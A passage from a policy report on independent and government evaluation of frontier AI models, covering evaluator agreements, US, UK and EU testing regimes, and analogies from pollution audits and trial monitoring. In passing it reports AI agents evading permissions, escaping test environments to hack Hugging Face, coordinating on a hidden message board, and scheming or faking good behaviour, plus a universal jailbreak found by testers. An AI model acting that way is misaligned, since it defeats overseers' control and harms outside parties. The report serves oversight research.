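| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | Two reports | One report, under Transluce's editorial control; no results on internal-only models |
| Escalation | Unclear | Through OpenAI's dispute process | OpenAI contact, then executives and the board's Safety and Security Committee; direct access to the committee if needed |
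| Power to stop work | None known | None known | None listed |

OpenAI's other two agreements are with METR and Goodfire. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within that run and take samples from relevant snapshots. METR also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitors. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will help monitor and debug training, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

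The METR agreement matters most for the timing of evaluation, because it lets METR study how a model's behaviour changed during training, which METR could not do with o3. The agreement covers only one training run, which OpenAI selected.

### Two standards for good terms

Two documents from 2026 contain proposals for what an evaluator should be able to demand. Charnock and colleagues organised their advice around seven questions that a developer and an evaluator have to settle before work begins.

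| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; agents' security controls and permissions; model alignment | All three at a minimum, and more areas later |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff and documents | Access equal to internal risk assessors or senior alignment researchers; reasons for every refusal |
| How long does the work last? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous, with flexible periodic reviews as a stopgap |
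| When does it take place? | When the developer chooses; periodically; after an event; unannounced | Continuously, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms govern it? | Access rights, security rules, independence, legal protections | Agree all of them in advance |
| What do evaluators publish? | Nothing, a notice, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions |
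| Where do serious concerns go? | Nowhere formal, a senior employee, the board or a government | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body; eventually a government if these fail |

They also want the developer to publish a reply saying which recommendations it will adopt, and then to report on its progress. OpenAI gave METR such a reply about gpt-oss in 2025.

The AI Evaluator Forum letter has five minimum conditions, and some are stricter. Evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Companies should bring in several organisations with different views and let them disagree in public. Evaluators should be able to speak to the board promptly, without anyone filtering what they say. They need protection against retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that will continue after an unflattering report. They should have the same access as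 senior employees who do similar assessments, and be able to talk candidly with staff one-to-one.

Anthropic's terms for METR come close to both standards on access, staff conversations and duration, but are weaker on evidence. The letter allows redactions that protect critical intellectual property, and Anthropic's secrets about faster research may well qualify. GovAI, however, wants detailed reports that include the evidence so that outsiders can scrutinise the findings, and METR could supply only part of that evidence. METR did follow GovAI's advice to state which redactions mattered to its conclusions.

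OpenAI's terms fall short on more points. Two of the agreements have fixed end dates, although Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027. OpenAI's approved list of contacts does not allow the candid conversations the letter asks for. The four assignments cover alignment and, in part, monitoring, but none focuses mainly on agents' permissions and security controls, even though those are what the agents got around on their way to Hugging Face.

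Transluce can study at least one internal-only model but can publish results only about released ones. This restriction is especially awkward because the danger that justified embedded evaluation comes largely from models the public cannot use, so the public would learn least about the most important risks.

OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, however, handles escalation very well. The board's Safety and Security Committee will receive the complete, unredacted findings, and Transluce can go to the committee directly if executives do not resolve a dispute. Directors will therefore have a written account from someone who does not report to the chief executive, which the directors who oversaw GPT-4 did not have.

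### Altman's promise

Mowshowitz argues that the November agreements do not fulfil Altman's pledge. Transluce wrote in its announcement that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. Von Arx asked readers to imagine an employee who had no Slack and could discuss company information only with approved colleagues. Mowshowitz also noticed that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but did not mention Altman's stronger promise. He worries that OpenAI is quietly backing away from that promise.

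Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, replied that assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models the company's researchers use. Gaby Raila, a spokesperson, said that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. Mowshowitz himself welcomes the programme, since nobody forced OpenAI to start it, and he thinks all four choices are credible.

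Raila is right that the practice is new, but that does not explain why OpenAI gave narrower access than Anthropic had shown was feasible a month earlier. OpenAI might reasonably want a trial with narrow access after a summer of security failures, but it could have said so and given a date for broader access. As of early December, OpenAI has not fulfilled the pledge, and the argument over Apollo's scope makes it harder to treat the pilot as a first step toward fulfilling it.

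### Money and friendship

The letter's rule against other significant business is a problem for some of the chosen evaluators, most clearly Goodfire. Mowshowitz relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. He takes the refusal as evidence of the company's motives, but says its assignment looks much like contract work. Goodfire's work may make OpenAI's models safer, but it would be misleading to count a firm that mainly advises OpenAI's own researchers as an independent check on them.

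Accenture earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it has an interest in customers trusting these models. It and Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. Unlike most small non-profits in the field, Accenture is large enough to survive losing a frontier developer such as Anthropic as a partner. Anthropic concedes that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. Transluce avoids part of the problem by taking no payment from OpenAI, which covers only its computing, equipment and workspace. But OpenAI chose Transluce and approves its staff, and an audit experiment in Gujarat suggests that who selects and pays an auditor can affect the findings.

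Gyges objects to METR's social ties to AI companies. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges argues that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and that many METR employees would fail a similar test. On this view, people who share a building, friends and worries are likely to overlook the same things, even if they are all honest.

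This criticism also applies to the field's own standards. The chief executive of Transluce and a METR employee signed the Evaluator Forum's letter in a personal capacity, as did Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the GovAI paper. Other signatories came from well outside this circle, including Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League and Vinh Nguyen, former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency.

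In METR's defence, few people know how to tell whether a model is faking good behaviour, and many of them have worked together. A stricter rule on friendships could leave the job to auditors who would not recognise a faked result. METR's November report also gave Anthropic's critics fresh grounds for regulation, so it was not a favour to the company. A shared outlook is more likely to affect which questions evaluators choose. METR, Apollo and Transluce are all looking for deceptive or misaligned models at OpenAI, and none of them is studying, for example, what happens when a safety team and a product manager disagree about a launch. The letter's remedy, more organisations with different expertise, would address this better than replacing METR.

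### What evaluators can do with access

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a more basic objection in its title. An evaluator may have access to a company's offices and computers and still lack a test that could show whether its systems are safe. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, made a related point about METR's work at Anthropic, saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

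METR's November assessment supports this. METR wrote that much of the evidence it saw at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about what it meant. Redaction can't explain that uncertainty, because METR had read the evidence in full. Access was progress because it shifted the disagreement from what the facts were to what they implied, but it did not resolve the disagreement.

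Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that the developer state a specific safety claim and the evaluator try to verify or falsify it. "Models have not attempted subversion during internal use" is a good claim to test because one clear counterexample would refute it. The evaluator then knows what access to ask for, and it is obvious when a refusal has left a claim untested. But the claims can leave out something important, such as the shared message board at OpenAI, which no one would have thought to make a claim about. GovAI therefore also wants evaluators to be free to look for problems that nobody has listed.

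Six people are also too few to watch a company the size of Anthropic, and Gyges thinks METR is too small to do it. GovAI expects demand to bring in more evaluators over time, but warns that the current ones may have to take staff away from testing models before release. Evaluators complained in July that they got only a few days of access for that testing, and they could end up with fewer people to do it.

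The last objection is about evaluators' power over the company. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place in large banks. Gyges replies that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it, whereas a bank cannot remove its supervisor. Anthropic holds that it remains responsible for the safety of its models and that evaluators make its conduct easier to verify. Neither GovAI nor the Evaluator Forum asks that evaluators be able to halt a training run, and an evaluator with that power would need some protection against being blamed for every delay.

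But there are many options between giving outside evaluators a veto and receiving their report weeks later. Under OpenAI's 30-minute rule, an automated alert can trigger a pause. Nothing in Transluce's published terms allows a warning from its staff to do the same.

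## Governments' claims to test new models first

A developer can stop inviting METR or Transluce, but it can't dismiss the government of the country it works in. Because a government can pass laws, restrict exports and cancel contracts, a developer may listen to government testers even when they have no formal say over a release. In 2026 the United States, Britain and the European Union all claimed a role in examining frontier models, and in September the American and British claims conflicted.

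### What officials bring to a test

Government testers' clearest advantage is classified knowledge. A private evaluator can measure how well a model finds software flaws, but it usually doesn't know which flaws foreign spies already exploit or which military systems contain them. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects classified networks, knows far more about both. Government testers also have no revenue that depends on the launch.

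Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), set up in 2023, has become the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, according to Bloomberg reporting relayed in Stan's *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (2026). Its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 shows that such a body can find out a lot about a model but has little power to impose requirements. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI rated the model the world's most capable on individual hacking tasks. GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours.

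AISI also attacked the safeguards meant to keep ordinary users from these abilities. Its experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past the safeguards on request after request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside red teamers had confirmed the fix. As with Claude Opus 4, the company itself vouched for the repair of a fault that outsiders had found. AISI could not properly test the final configuration, but despite AISI's official status, OpenAI had no duty to wait for its verdict and released the model to the public.

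Transformer concludes that no frontier developer should be the one to decide whether such a model is safe to release. That doesn't show that officials would decide better. The Commerce Department had trouble that spring even choosing someone to run the American testing centre, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It had reportedly lined up Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, then changed its mind while he was going through the hiring formalities. The job reportedly went to Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall may do it well, but the centre has to compete with AI companies for scarce researchers, and episodes like this could make that harder.

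Governments may also want to use the models they test. In April the NSA was reportedly using Claude Mythos Preview, even though the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On June 5 President Donald Trump told the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes. An agency that hopes to use a model for hacking has good reason to examine it early and thoroughly, but less reason to tell anyone else what it found.

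### From voluntary agreements to Executive Order 14409

A 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump rescinded it in January 2025. That left voluntary agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in August 2024 with the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the parent body of what is now CAISI. The agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that they did not provide for publishing anything about the tests and did not include every frontier developer. Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to pre-release reviews as well.

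Trump's Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, 2026, gave the central judgement to the NSA instead (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). Several agencies develop classified tests of hacking ability, and the NSA's director, after consulting other officials, sets the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model will count while it is still under development. If it will, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government also helps the developer choose those partners.

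An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the White House called off a signing ceremony planned for May 21 because of worries about American competitiveness, and the final version shortened the period to 30 days. That is still more time than most private evaluators have had, including METR with GPT-5.

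Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that officials finished the testing framework by their August deadline and began discussing next steps. Participation is voluntary. Because the tests are classified, outsiders cannot judge whether the threshold is sensible or whether officials applied it consistently.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the evaluation standards, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure buildings and suitable staff, and they take no money from AI developers. But they work under contract to the Defense Department,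 which includes the NSA, so they would be less independent of the agency whose work they were checking than of the developers. Their assessment would still be better than having no second technical opinion.

The order also covers only one kind of danger. A model that schemed as readily as the early version of Claude Opus 4, but had modest hacking skills, would fall outside it. CAISI's name suggests a broader remit, but under the order NIST, its parent agency, is only one of the bodies that the lead agencies consult.

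### When officials see a model and whether they can delay it

The 30-day window ends on the date a developer plans to share a model with partners. The developer's own staff may start using the model weeks before the window opens. If the order had applied to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced for partners on April 7, a full 30-day review would have begun on about March 8, nearly two weeks after the company's staff started using the model. The research model that powered most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack would never have triggered the window, because OpenAI did not plan to release it to anyone. A developer could still approach the government earlier, but the order doesn't call for this.

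The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models, so officials have no formal power to delay a release. The Congressional Research Service notes that a voluntary scheme could go wrong if a major developer declines to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problem. But companies are unlikely to treat the invitation as a mere suggestion. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), written by the law firm Skadden for its clients, advises developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days.

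The companies had other reasons to cooperate. By early July, the Trump administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. Bloomberg reported that the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, which may refer to the same action. The administration also asked OpenAI to restrict the release of GPT-5.6, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the White House was now dictating which organisations could have the newest models, a choice the companies had previously made themselves. A White House official replied that the White House does not provide approvals for private companies' releases.

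So officials seem able to delay a release by means that the order does not describe. Asking a company to wait can be quick, and in an emergency it might be the only option quick enough. But the company can't point to a published standard that its model meets, and the public can't tell whether officials were concerned about danger, diplomacy or a quarrel with the company. A licensing law would be slower, but it would have to specify both the standard and the grounds for delay.

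The White House Accord on Super Intelligence gives officials no testing role. Trump signed it on September 29 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- controls on a model's capabilities and alignment, during training as well as deployment;
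- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

The fourth layer would have helped the OpenAI directors who had to learn informally about the GPT-4 trial in India. The accord also applies earlier than the June order because it covers training. But the auditor examines the controls and has no power to hold back a model, and the two-page text creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

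### The dispute over British access

Until September, leading developers had voluntarily let AISI test models before release. Anthropic then launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access, as the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of US organisations and that the company was working with the government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

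On September 22 Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic had now declined to submit a model to AISI for the second time in a month. It is less clear what OpenAI did, and the company declined to comment.

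A senior US official gave two reasons for going first, according to a Politico report cited in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The official said the government wanted to secure American systems before letting partners see the models, and that it was entitled to go first "because they're American companies". The official added that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. The US may always have received the models before the UK, but AISI still tested GPT-5.5 before its release in April, so going second had not previously prevented testing before launch.

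The security argument has some merit. If a model can find unknown flaws in widely used software, each additional group with access is another chance for a leak, and defenders need time to repair those flaws before attackers get similar tools. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software, so they need that time too. The delay also kept AISI, which has the most money of any government testing body and a record of breaking OpenAI's safeguards, from examining a model while its developer could still easily change it. If the two governments must test one after the other, a developer in a hurry will be tempted to skip the second test.

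Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, lobbied Washington to withdraw its request, according to the Telegraph. The newspaper reported on October 11 that the administration had done so, and that American developers could again give AISI early access without damaging their relations with the White House. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story carried by the Straits Times, described this as part of a softer American position on safety. On October 9, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

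Narayan confirmed the outcome in London on October 12 and said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. When Bloomberg asked whether the deal would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". The press reports mention no written agreement or fixed testing period, and they don't make clear whether American officials still see each model first. As of December, Britain's restored access depends on an understanding that Washington could reverse again, and Britain cannot itself compel an American company to submit a model.

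### Legal duties to bring in outsiders

The European Union has gone furthest in writing outside evaluation into its rules. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, test models that could cause very large-scale harm.

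The clause has two exceptions. A developer does not need outside evaluators if the new model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed. It also does not need them if it looks for qualified evaluators early enough and can't find any, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Both exceptions are reasonable, but the developer is the first to decide whether they apply. The developer also chooses the evaluator, who can't veto the release.

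American states have asked for less, or for checks that come later. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model's catastrophic risks, and a company can comply by disclosing that none did. Illinois's SB 315 provides for an annual audit. AVERI, a non-profit that promotes the auditing of AI companies, had earlier endorsed another Illinois bill, which would have required checks on whether companies followed their own safety policies. An annual audit could reveal that a company had skipped a review, as Microsoft reportedly did in India, but probably long after the model's release. Auditing a company against its own policy also gives it a reason to promise less. In February, without any such law in place, Anthropic dropped its original pause commitment from its policy.

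### The European inquiry and the research exemption

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. No American or British tester has comparable legal powers.

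The first use of these powers may concern testing. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by mid-October the Commission's AI Office was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked other companies. On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was assessing the companies' answers and could open formal investigations that month.

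Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests. The Act excludes research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market, so that laboratories can experiment without treating every prototype as a product. The argument is strong for OpenAI's research model and weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the tests, which OpenAI did release.

The Commission has at least two possible replies. First, developers of the riskiest models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, which the Commission's guidelines count from the start of the main training run. But these duties apply to companies that put a model on the market, so they may not cover a model kept in-house. Second, the exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", and Hugging Face's production systems were real. However, the Act defines such testing as a deliberate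 way to gather data outside a laboratory, and OpenAI had tried to keep its agents isolated.

The exemption made more sense when a model in a laboratory could do little harm to anyone outside the laboratory. If the broad reading prevails, the Commission will be able to inspect a model that a company sells in Europe, but not the earlier tests in which the company first learns what the model can do. A company could also keep its most dangerous model out of the Commission's reach by never selling it.

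## Experiments on auditors, trial monitors and product managers

Researchers in other fields have varied who does the checking or who makes the decision, and compared the results. Past AI releases can't be rerun this way, so nobody can know how the launch of GPT-4o would have gone with a different person in charge, or what Anthropic would have done if Apollo Research had tested the final version of Claude Opus 4. None of the experiments described here involved an AI model, so their value depends on how closely the work in them resembles testing one.

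### Factory auditors in Gujarat

The closest comparison is with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting factories there have had to submit a yearly report from an outside auditor, who visits three times and samples the air and waste water. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The regulator could decertify an auditor for a false report, and no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. But auditors and factories told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while an honest audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000.

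In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator to test a different system. They randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions to it for two years. These factories had to use an auditor the researchers picked at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, nearly twice the average price. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings. In the second year, the most accurate auditors also earned more than the least accurate.

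The engineers made similar checks at factories under the old system. Auditors there reported that 93% of factories were within the limit for particles from boiler chimneys, but the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as acceptable.

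The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. By the paper's figures, roughly a third of the readings that auditors called acceptable under the old system were really over the limit, compared with about one in twelve under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at factories that had not chosen or paid them, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

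Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The dirtiest factories probably responded because honest reports were likely to bring them severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it was less than one and a half times the limit.

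Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together, so they cannot say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses had some effect of their own. The researchers also argue that the changes depend on each other. An auditor can still take a bribe if nobody rechecks the work, and still benefits from a reputation for leniency if the factory can hire someone else.

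AI developers also choose their evaluators and often pay them, so the case for assigning and funding evaluators independently is fairly strong. The benefit would probably be smaller than in Gujarat, because no one has shown that AI evaluators invent results. Assignment would also be harder. In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, all certified for the same standard job. Very few organisations can test a model for scheming, so a random draw might pick one that couldn't do the work.

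Rechecking is easier to copy, since a second team could repeat a random sample of an evaluator's tests if it had access to the same version of the model. Repeating the tests would not always show whether the evaluator was right, because two competent teams could honestly disagree about GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities, whereas the dust from a chimney can be measured. The reform in Gujarat also had official backing. 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* notes that the pollution regulator approved the changes and had staff on the study team. If a similar reform of AI evaluation lacked such backing, a developer could refuse to admit an evaluator it had not chosen.

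### How much a pass tells you

An invented example shows how much an evaluator's leniency matters. Suppose 10% of new models are unsafe, and two evaluators each pass 90% of the safe ones. The strict evaluator passes 20% of the unsafe models and the lenient one passes 60%. If each tests the same 1,000 models, the results are as follows.

| Result | Strict evaluator | Lenient evaluator |
|---|---|---|
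| Safe models that pass, out of 900 | 810 | 810 |
| Unsafe models that pass, out of 100 | 20 | 60 |
| All models that pass | 830 | 870 |
| Chance that a model that passed is unsafe | 2.4% | 6.9% |
| Chance that a model that failed is unsafe | 47% | 31% |

Of the 830 models that the strict evaluator passed, 20 were unsafe (2.4%), compared with 60 of the 870 that the lenient evaluator passed (6.9%). A lenient pass still lowers the risk from 10% to 6.9%, but it leaves nearly three times as much risk as a strict pass.

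These two evaluators would be hard to tell apart from their published results, since one passes 83% of models and the other 87%, and both raise the same number of false alarms. To compare them, someone would have to test both on models with known faults and count how many each missed. The engineers in Gujarat could check auditors against a second reading, but AI developers would have to build faulty models for the purpose.

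Letting the developer try again can undo much of the benefit of a strict evaluator. Suppose the developer may take the test up to three times and publish only a pass, and that each attempt is independent. An unsafe model then has a 49% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.8³), and the risk that a passing model is unsafe rises from 2.4% to about 5%. Requiring passes from two independent strict evaluators lowers that risk to about 0.5%, but 171 of the 900 safe models would fail, instead of 90. The risk would fall less if the two evaluators shared blind spots.

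Nobody knows the real numbers for AI models, and "safe" and "unsafe" are simplifications. But the risk that remains after a pass depends heavily on how many models are unsafe to begin with. If 30% were unsafe, a model passed by the same strict evaluator would still have an 8.7% chance of being unsafe. So as models become more dangerous, a pass from an equally good evaluator will give the public less assurance.

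### Product managers and failing launches

A good evaluator's warning is of little use if the person who receives it is determined to continue. Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997), in *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, ran controlled experiments in which senior executives decided whether to continue with a failing new product. The executives showed a strong bias towards continuing, which psychologists call escalation of commitment.

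The researchers then tested five ways to reduce the bias. Neither giving executives better information nor asking them at launch to write their own rule for when to stop made much difference. The two most effective methods were committing them at launch to a predetermined rule and having a new person decide whether to stop.

The failure of self-written rules is a concern for AI companies because they write their own safety frameworks. The comparison is not exact, since a framework is public and exists before the model it applies to. For a manager in charge of one launch, a framework may work much like a rule set by superiors. But it gives less protection against a chief executive who can have it rewritten.

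A rule to halt development at a time horizon of 100 hours could have either stopped or allowed further work on GPT-5.6 Sol, depending on how METR counted cheating. Developers would have to decide in advance how to score cheating as well as where to set the limit.

Bringing in someone new is easier in an experiment than in a company, because a researcher can give the newcomer a complete case file. At an AI developer, the people who built the model would probably prepare the file, and a director from outside the field might not notice what was missing. The new person could instead come from another part of the company, as long as they understood the tests and had not promised anyone a launch date.

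The experiments may also understate the pressure to continue with a dangerous model. Stopping a failing product is usually in the company's interest because the product loses money, but a model that fails a safety test may still be an excellent product. When OpenAI launched HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, the company's figures showed that users liked it. Executives who continue in that position may be making a reasonable commercial judgement while leaving most of the risk to other people, and a new executive with the same bonus might make the same decision.

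### Committees that monitor medical trials

A rule written in advance and reviewers who are not running the project worked best on the product managers, and medicine has long used both. A data monitoring committee is a small group of outside experts, usually doctors and at least one statistician, who examine the results of a clinical trial while it is still running. The sponsor, often a drug company, normally appoints and pays them, but they should have no financial stake in the outcome.

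Trial monitoring committees typically hold meetings in two parts. In the open session, the sponsor and the researchers report on practical matters such as recruitment and missing data. They then leave, and in the closed session the committee compares deaths, side effects and benefits between the patients who are getting the drug and those who are not. The statistician who prepared the figures may stay to explain them.

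One good reason to keep the sponsor out is that it could alter the trial in its own favour if it knew which group was doing better. The news could also move its share price or lead doctors to stop enrolling patients before the evidence was firm.

The trial's planners decide in advance when the committee will look at the results and how strong the evidence must be for it to recommend stopping. They require strong evidence because each extra look adds another chance of a false alarm. If a drug has no effect and the committee applies the usual 5% test of significance at five evenly spaced reviews, it has about a 14% chance of seeing a "significant" difference at least once. One common rule therefore requires a result that chance alone would produce less than once in a thousand trials. Committees treat these limits as guidance, weigh other evidence too, and may act on weaker evidence when the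 concern is harm.

The committee can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop, but the sponsor usually makes the decision. A sponsor that ignored a warning about deaths would have to answer to regulators and ethics boards. In December 2006 Pfizer stopped a large trial of torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug it had expected to sell very well, after its monitoring committee reported more deaths among patients taking it.

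A monitoring committee has no more formal power than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. But its members don't work for the person they advise, and outsiders can penalise a company that ignores them. An AI version would be much weaker if no outsiders could penalise the company.

Excluding the developer from the results would be a mistake in most model tests. A drug company does not need to see interim results to keep patients safe, because the trial's monitoring committee does that, but an AI developer has to know quickly if an agent has escaped, since only its own staff can shut the agent down. The developer could still leave the room while outside evaluators discussed the results and wrote their recommendation. Transluce's right to go directly to the OpenAI board's safety committee comes fairly close to this arrangement.

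A model test also lacks the comparison group that makes a drug trial easy to interpret. If more patients die on the drug than on the placebo, the committee has a clear question to answer. An evaluator who finds 20 alarming transcripts has to judge how serious they are without knowing how many similar ones a harmless model would have produced. Anthropic runs the same tests on an older model in its audits, which helps, but the older model may have the same fault.

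### Facts that only one person knows

Committees also have weaknesses. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked students in groups of four to choose the best of three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points, and the other two had four each. When every student had read all the information about the candidates, 15 of 18 groups (83%) chose A.

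For another 38 groups, the researchers divided up the information. Each student learned all of A's bad points but only two of the good ones, and no two students in a group got the same two. Together, the four students still knew everything about A, and the researchers had warned them that others might know things they did not. Only 18% of these groups chose A. Psychologists now call this kind of problem a hidden profile.

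Discussion mostly strengthened the opinions students already held. In one version of the experiment, support for the inferior candidate B rose from 61% before discussion to 75% afterwards. Students were more likely to mention facts that supported their own choice, and any of the four students in a group could bring up a fact they all knew. The seven groups that chose the best candidate, A, all happened to include at least two people who had preferred A from the start.

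Lightle, Kagel and Arkes tested whether the students chose badly because they did not care enough about an imaginary election. They gave each characteristic a fixed value and paid participants for the right choice, but their groups found the best candidate less often than they would have by guessing. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 hidden-profile studies from 25 years and found that groups decided better when they discussed more of the unshared facts. Most of the groups had three or four members, but the limited evidence on larger groups suggests that they do worse.

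This is directly relevant to the weeks before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, when one team had seen the agents' message board and the leaders handling a later outage did not know it existed. A long meeting with everyone might not have been enough, since people might have talked mainly about the outage, which they all knew about. It would be safer for each team to write down what it had seen and for everyone to read all the notes before the discussion, which would put them in the same position as the students who had read everything.

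AI engineers can check the logs and meet again the next day, whereas the students had to hand back their descriptions before the discussion and rely on memory. *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* also raises the possibility that groups overlook fewer unshared facts when they believe a problem has a provable answer. Reviewers could therefore start with questions that have one, such as whether an agent reached the internet, and argue afterwards about whether the model is safe enough to release, which can't be proven.

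Disagreement can also help. Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues found in *Group decision making in hidden profile situations* (2006) that groups whose members initially disagreed solved hidden profiles more often, even when nobody had started with the right answer. Stasser and Titus had hoped to see the same effect when they split their students between candidates B and C, but those groups did no better than the rest. The 2006 result is more encouraging for mixed panels, though it doesn't mean that every kind of disagreement helps.

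### Appointed critics and real ones

If a group has no real dissenter, its leader can appoint someone to play one, known as a devil's advocate. *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether a devil's advocate works as well as a real dissenter.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), a first-person account of the research, describes groups of four discussing a management problem by computer over eight rounds. One member of each group secretly worked for the experimenters and typed the same prepared arguments in every version. In one version, the others thought this person was a genuine dissenter. In three more, they knew that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and the advocate's real opinion was either unknown, opposed to the arguments or in agreement with them.

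Participants came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, only after real dissent. A devil's advocate had no significant effect, even when participants knew that the advocate believed the arguments. In an earlier experiment, participants discussed how much money to award in an injury case. Those who faced a real dissenter thought about both sides, while those who faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their own view. One explanation is that people don't expect to change the mind of someone playing a part, so they take the arguments less seriously.

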